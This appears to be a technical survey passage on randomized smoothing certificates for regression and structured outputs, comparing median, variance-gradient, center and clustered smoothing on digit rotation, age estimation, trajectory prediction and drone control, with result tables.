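Zhang and Frank compared their bounds with trimmed smoothing on a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. They used 100 images, allowed the prediction to change by up to 10 degrees, and chose the best noise level for each method. They also tested a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. Their strongest bound combines the average, variance, gradient and known range of the outputs.

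| Method | Digits: mean radius | Digits: images without a certificate | Ages: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, variance and range | 0.090 | – | 1.651 |
| The same with the gradient | 0.210 | 0 | 2.152 |
| Trimmed average | 0.120 | 6 | 0.817 |

At a radius of 0.15, the method with the gradient gave correct, certified predictions for 95% of the digits, compared with 39% for trimmed smoothing. It also worked at high noise levels, where trimmed smoothing certified nothing. On two of the 100 digits, an attack within the certified radius moved the prediction too far. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error, which their 95% confidence level allows for.

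They did not compare their method with the percentile bound, and they mention Chiang and colleagues only as related work. They describe that work as dividing the output into discrete values, although the percentile lemma handles continuous outputs directly. Trimming 49% at each end gives nearly the median, but with a weaker certificate than the percentile lemma's.

The percentile bound might have done well here. The gradient method reached its mean radius of 0.210 with σ = 0.75, a ratio of 0.28. At that ratio the median's limits are the 39th and 61st percentiles, so a median would be certified to within 10 degrees if no more than 39% of the noisy predictions were over 10 degrees too high and no more than 39% were over 10 degrees too low. As few as 22% could lie within the tolerance, whereas trimmed smoothing needs more than half. The results show that the gradient method has an advantage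 over trimmed smoothing, but we can't tell whether it would do better than median smoothing without the distribution of the predictions.

### Center smoothing for structured outputs

Median smoothing treats each number separately, so it can combine edges from different boxes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) summarises the output as a whole. It needs only a measure of the distance between two outputs, such as 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

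To certify the result for a perturbation budget ε, the method finds a radius R such that the ball of radius R around the centre contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs, which is 92.5% in the running example. After any perturbation smaller than ε, more than half of the outputs are still inside this ball. At least half are also inside a ball around the new centre, whose radius is at most R. The two balls therefore share a point, so by the triangle inequality their centres are at most 2R apart.

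Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the guaranteed distance to 3R, but ensures that the result is always an output the model produced. For a box, the certificate covers all four edges together. If the guaranteed distance is 0.2, the box after an attack has an IoU of at least 80% with the original smoothed box.

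For a single number, the median is clearly better than center smoothing. R is 8.9 pixels in the running example, so center smoothing guarantees that the output moves by at most 17.8 pixels in theory, or 26.7 with the practical approximation. Center smoothing also takes more computation. Kumar and Goldstein used 10,000 copies to find the center and a million to certify it.

Center smoothing is more useful for outputs such as segmented images, where certifying every pixel separately leaves many pixels undecided. It also works with measures of how similar two images look to people. Some of these measures satisfy the triangle inequality only approximately, and for those measures the certified bound is larger by a constant factor.

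### Clustered smoothing for several likely outcomes

At the junction described earlier, even the median can match neither manoeuvre. Suppose the model predicts how far the oncoming car will have moved sideways in two seconds. On 45% of the noisy copies it predicts that the car will wait, staying near 0 metres, and on another 45% that it will turn, ending up near 6 metres. The other 10% of predictions are spread in between. The median is then about 3 metres, although 0 and 6 metres are each far more likely. At ε/σ = 1.44, the certified limits on the median run from about 0 to 6 metres.

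In August 2026, Figueiredo and colleagues introduced clustered smoothing, which keeps the two outcomes separate. It groups the noisy outputs into clusters, takes a trimmed average within each, and returns one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs. In the example, the result would be close to 0 metres about half the time and close to 6 metres the other half.

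The certificate gives a lower limit on the probability that the result falls inside one of several boxes, one box per cluster. It applies the same worst-case formula to the share of outputs in each cluster and the share in each box, then combines the results. The boxes can be much smaller than one interval covering both outcomes. But the certificate gives little information about which outcome is more likely, since a perturbation of 1.44σ could change a cluster's share from 50% to anything between 7.5% and 92.5%.

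The proof also requires the same clusters for the clean input and the attacked one. A deployed system would normally form the clusters from the input it receives, which may already be adversarial. The certificate then describes what the clean input would have given with those clusters, not with clusters formed from its own outputs.

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on 200 situations from a driving simulator. Their automated car went ahead if it gave the other driver at least a 95% chance of waiting. Both cars went in 2.5% of cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with ordinary averaging and 16.5% with trimmed smoothing. This measure favours caution, since a car that never went ahead would score zero. The clustered predictions were also closer to the model's original distribution (a distance of 3.80, compared with 5.18 for trimmed smoothing), so the extra caution reflected real uncertainty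 in the model.

They also smoothed the controller of a small drone that could fly around an obstacle on either side. Trimmed smoothing merged the two routes and steered towards the obstacle. In one simulation of 100 flights, 41 crashed with trimmed smoothing, 36 with the original controller and 10 with clustered smoothing. The guarantee covers each steering command separately, not the whole flight.

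### Averaging traffic predictions under attack

Some of the same researchers had already tested plain averaging against deliberate attacks. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, from March 2026, averages the predictions from 20 noisy copies of a car's recent path. It adds noise either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. Adding noise to the control inputs gives more realistic paths. The attacks altered the path by up to 1 metre while keeping it physically possible.

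The table shows the average error in metres for two prediction models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and at German roundabouts (rounD). All smoothed rows use the smallest noise level, 0.25 metres.

| Data and model | Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
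| rounD, Trajectron++ | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | none | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

The benefit ranges from very large at the roundabouts to almost nothing for Trajectron++ in the simulator. At the roundabouts, the error of Trajectron++ roughly tripled when there was no attack, despite the abstract's claim that the gain comes without a loss of accuracy. The wrong kind of noise can also increase the error under attack. Strong noise on the controls, without retraining, doubled the same model's error under the weakest attack to 10.6 metres, compared with no defence.

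The attacks were probably not the strongest possible. In the last row, the error is smaller when the attacker may change the path by up to 1 metre than when the limit is 0.25 metres. With ideal attacks, a larger limit would never reduce the error, because the attacker could still make the smaller change.

The paper gives no certificates and doesn't test the median. It leaves to future work whether the guarantees for trimmed averages would be tight enough to be useful for predicting traffic.

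### The methods side by side

The shifts in this table are for the running example, with a perturbation of 1.44σ and exact probabilities. The figure for trimmed averages applies to trimming close to one half.

| Summary | Information needed | Guarantee | Largest shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Two percentiles of the outputs | Interval for the median | 7.2 pixels | Wide limits when outputs form separate groups |
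| Average, range only | Average, lowest and highest possible output | Interval for the average | 272 pixels | Ignores how tightly the outputs cluster |
| Average, full distribution | Shares above many thresholds, and the range | Interval for the average | 7.2 pixels | Much wider with a finite sample |
| Average, variance | Variance | Interval for the average | 13.2 pixels | Grows quickly with the budget |
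| Average, variance and gradient | Variance and length of the gradient | Interval for the average | 7.2 to 13.2 pixels | Confidence only approximate |
| Trimmed average | Share of outputs in a chosen range | Probability that the result stays in the range | 8.9 pixels | Counts misses on both sides together |
| Center of the smallest ball | Distances between outputs | Largest distance between the two results | 17.8 pixels | Loose for single numbers, many copies needed |
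| Clustered trimmed averages | Shares of outputs in each cluster and box | Probability that the result falls in one of the boxes | – | Depends on the clustering, and outcome probabilities can shift |
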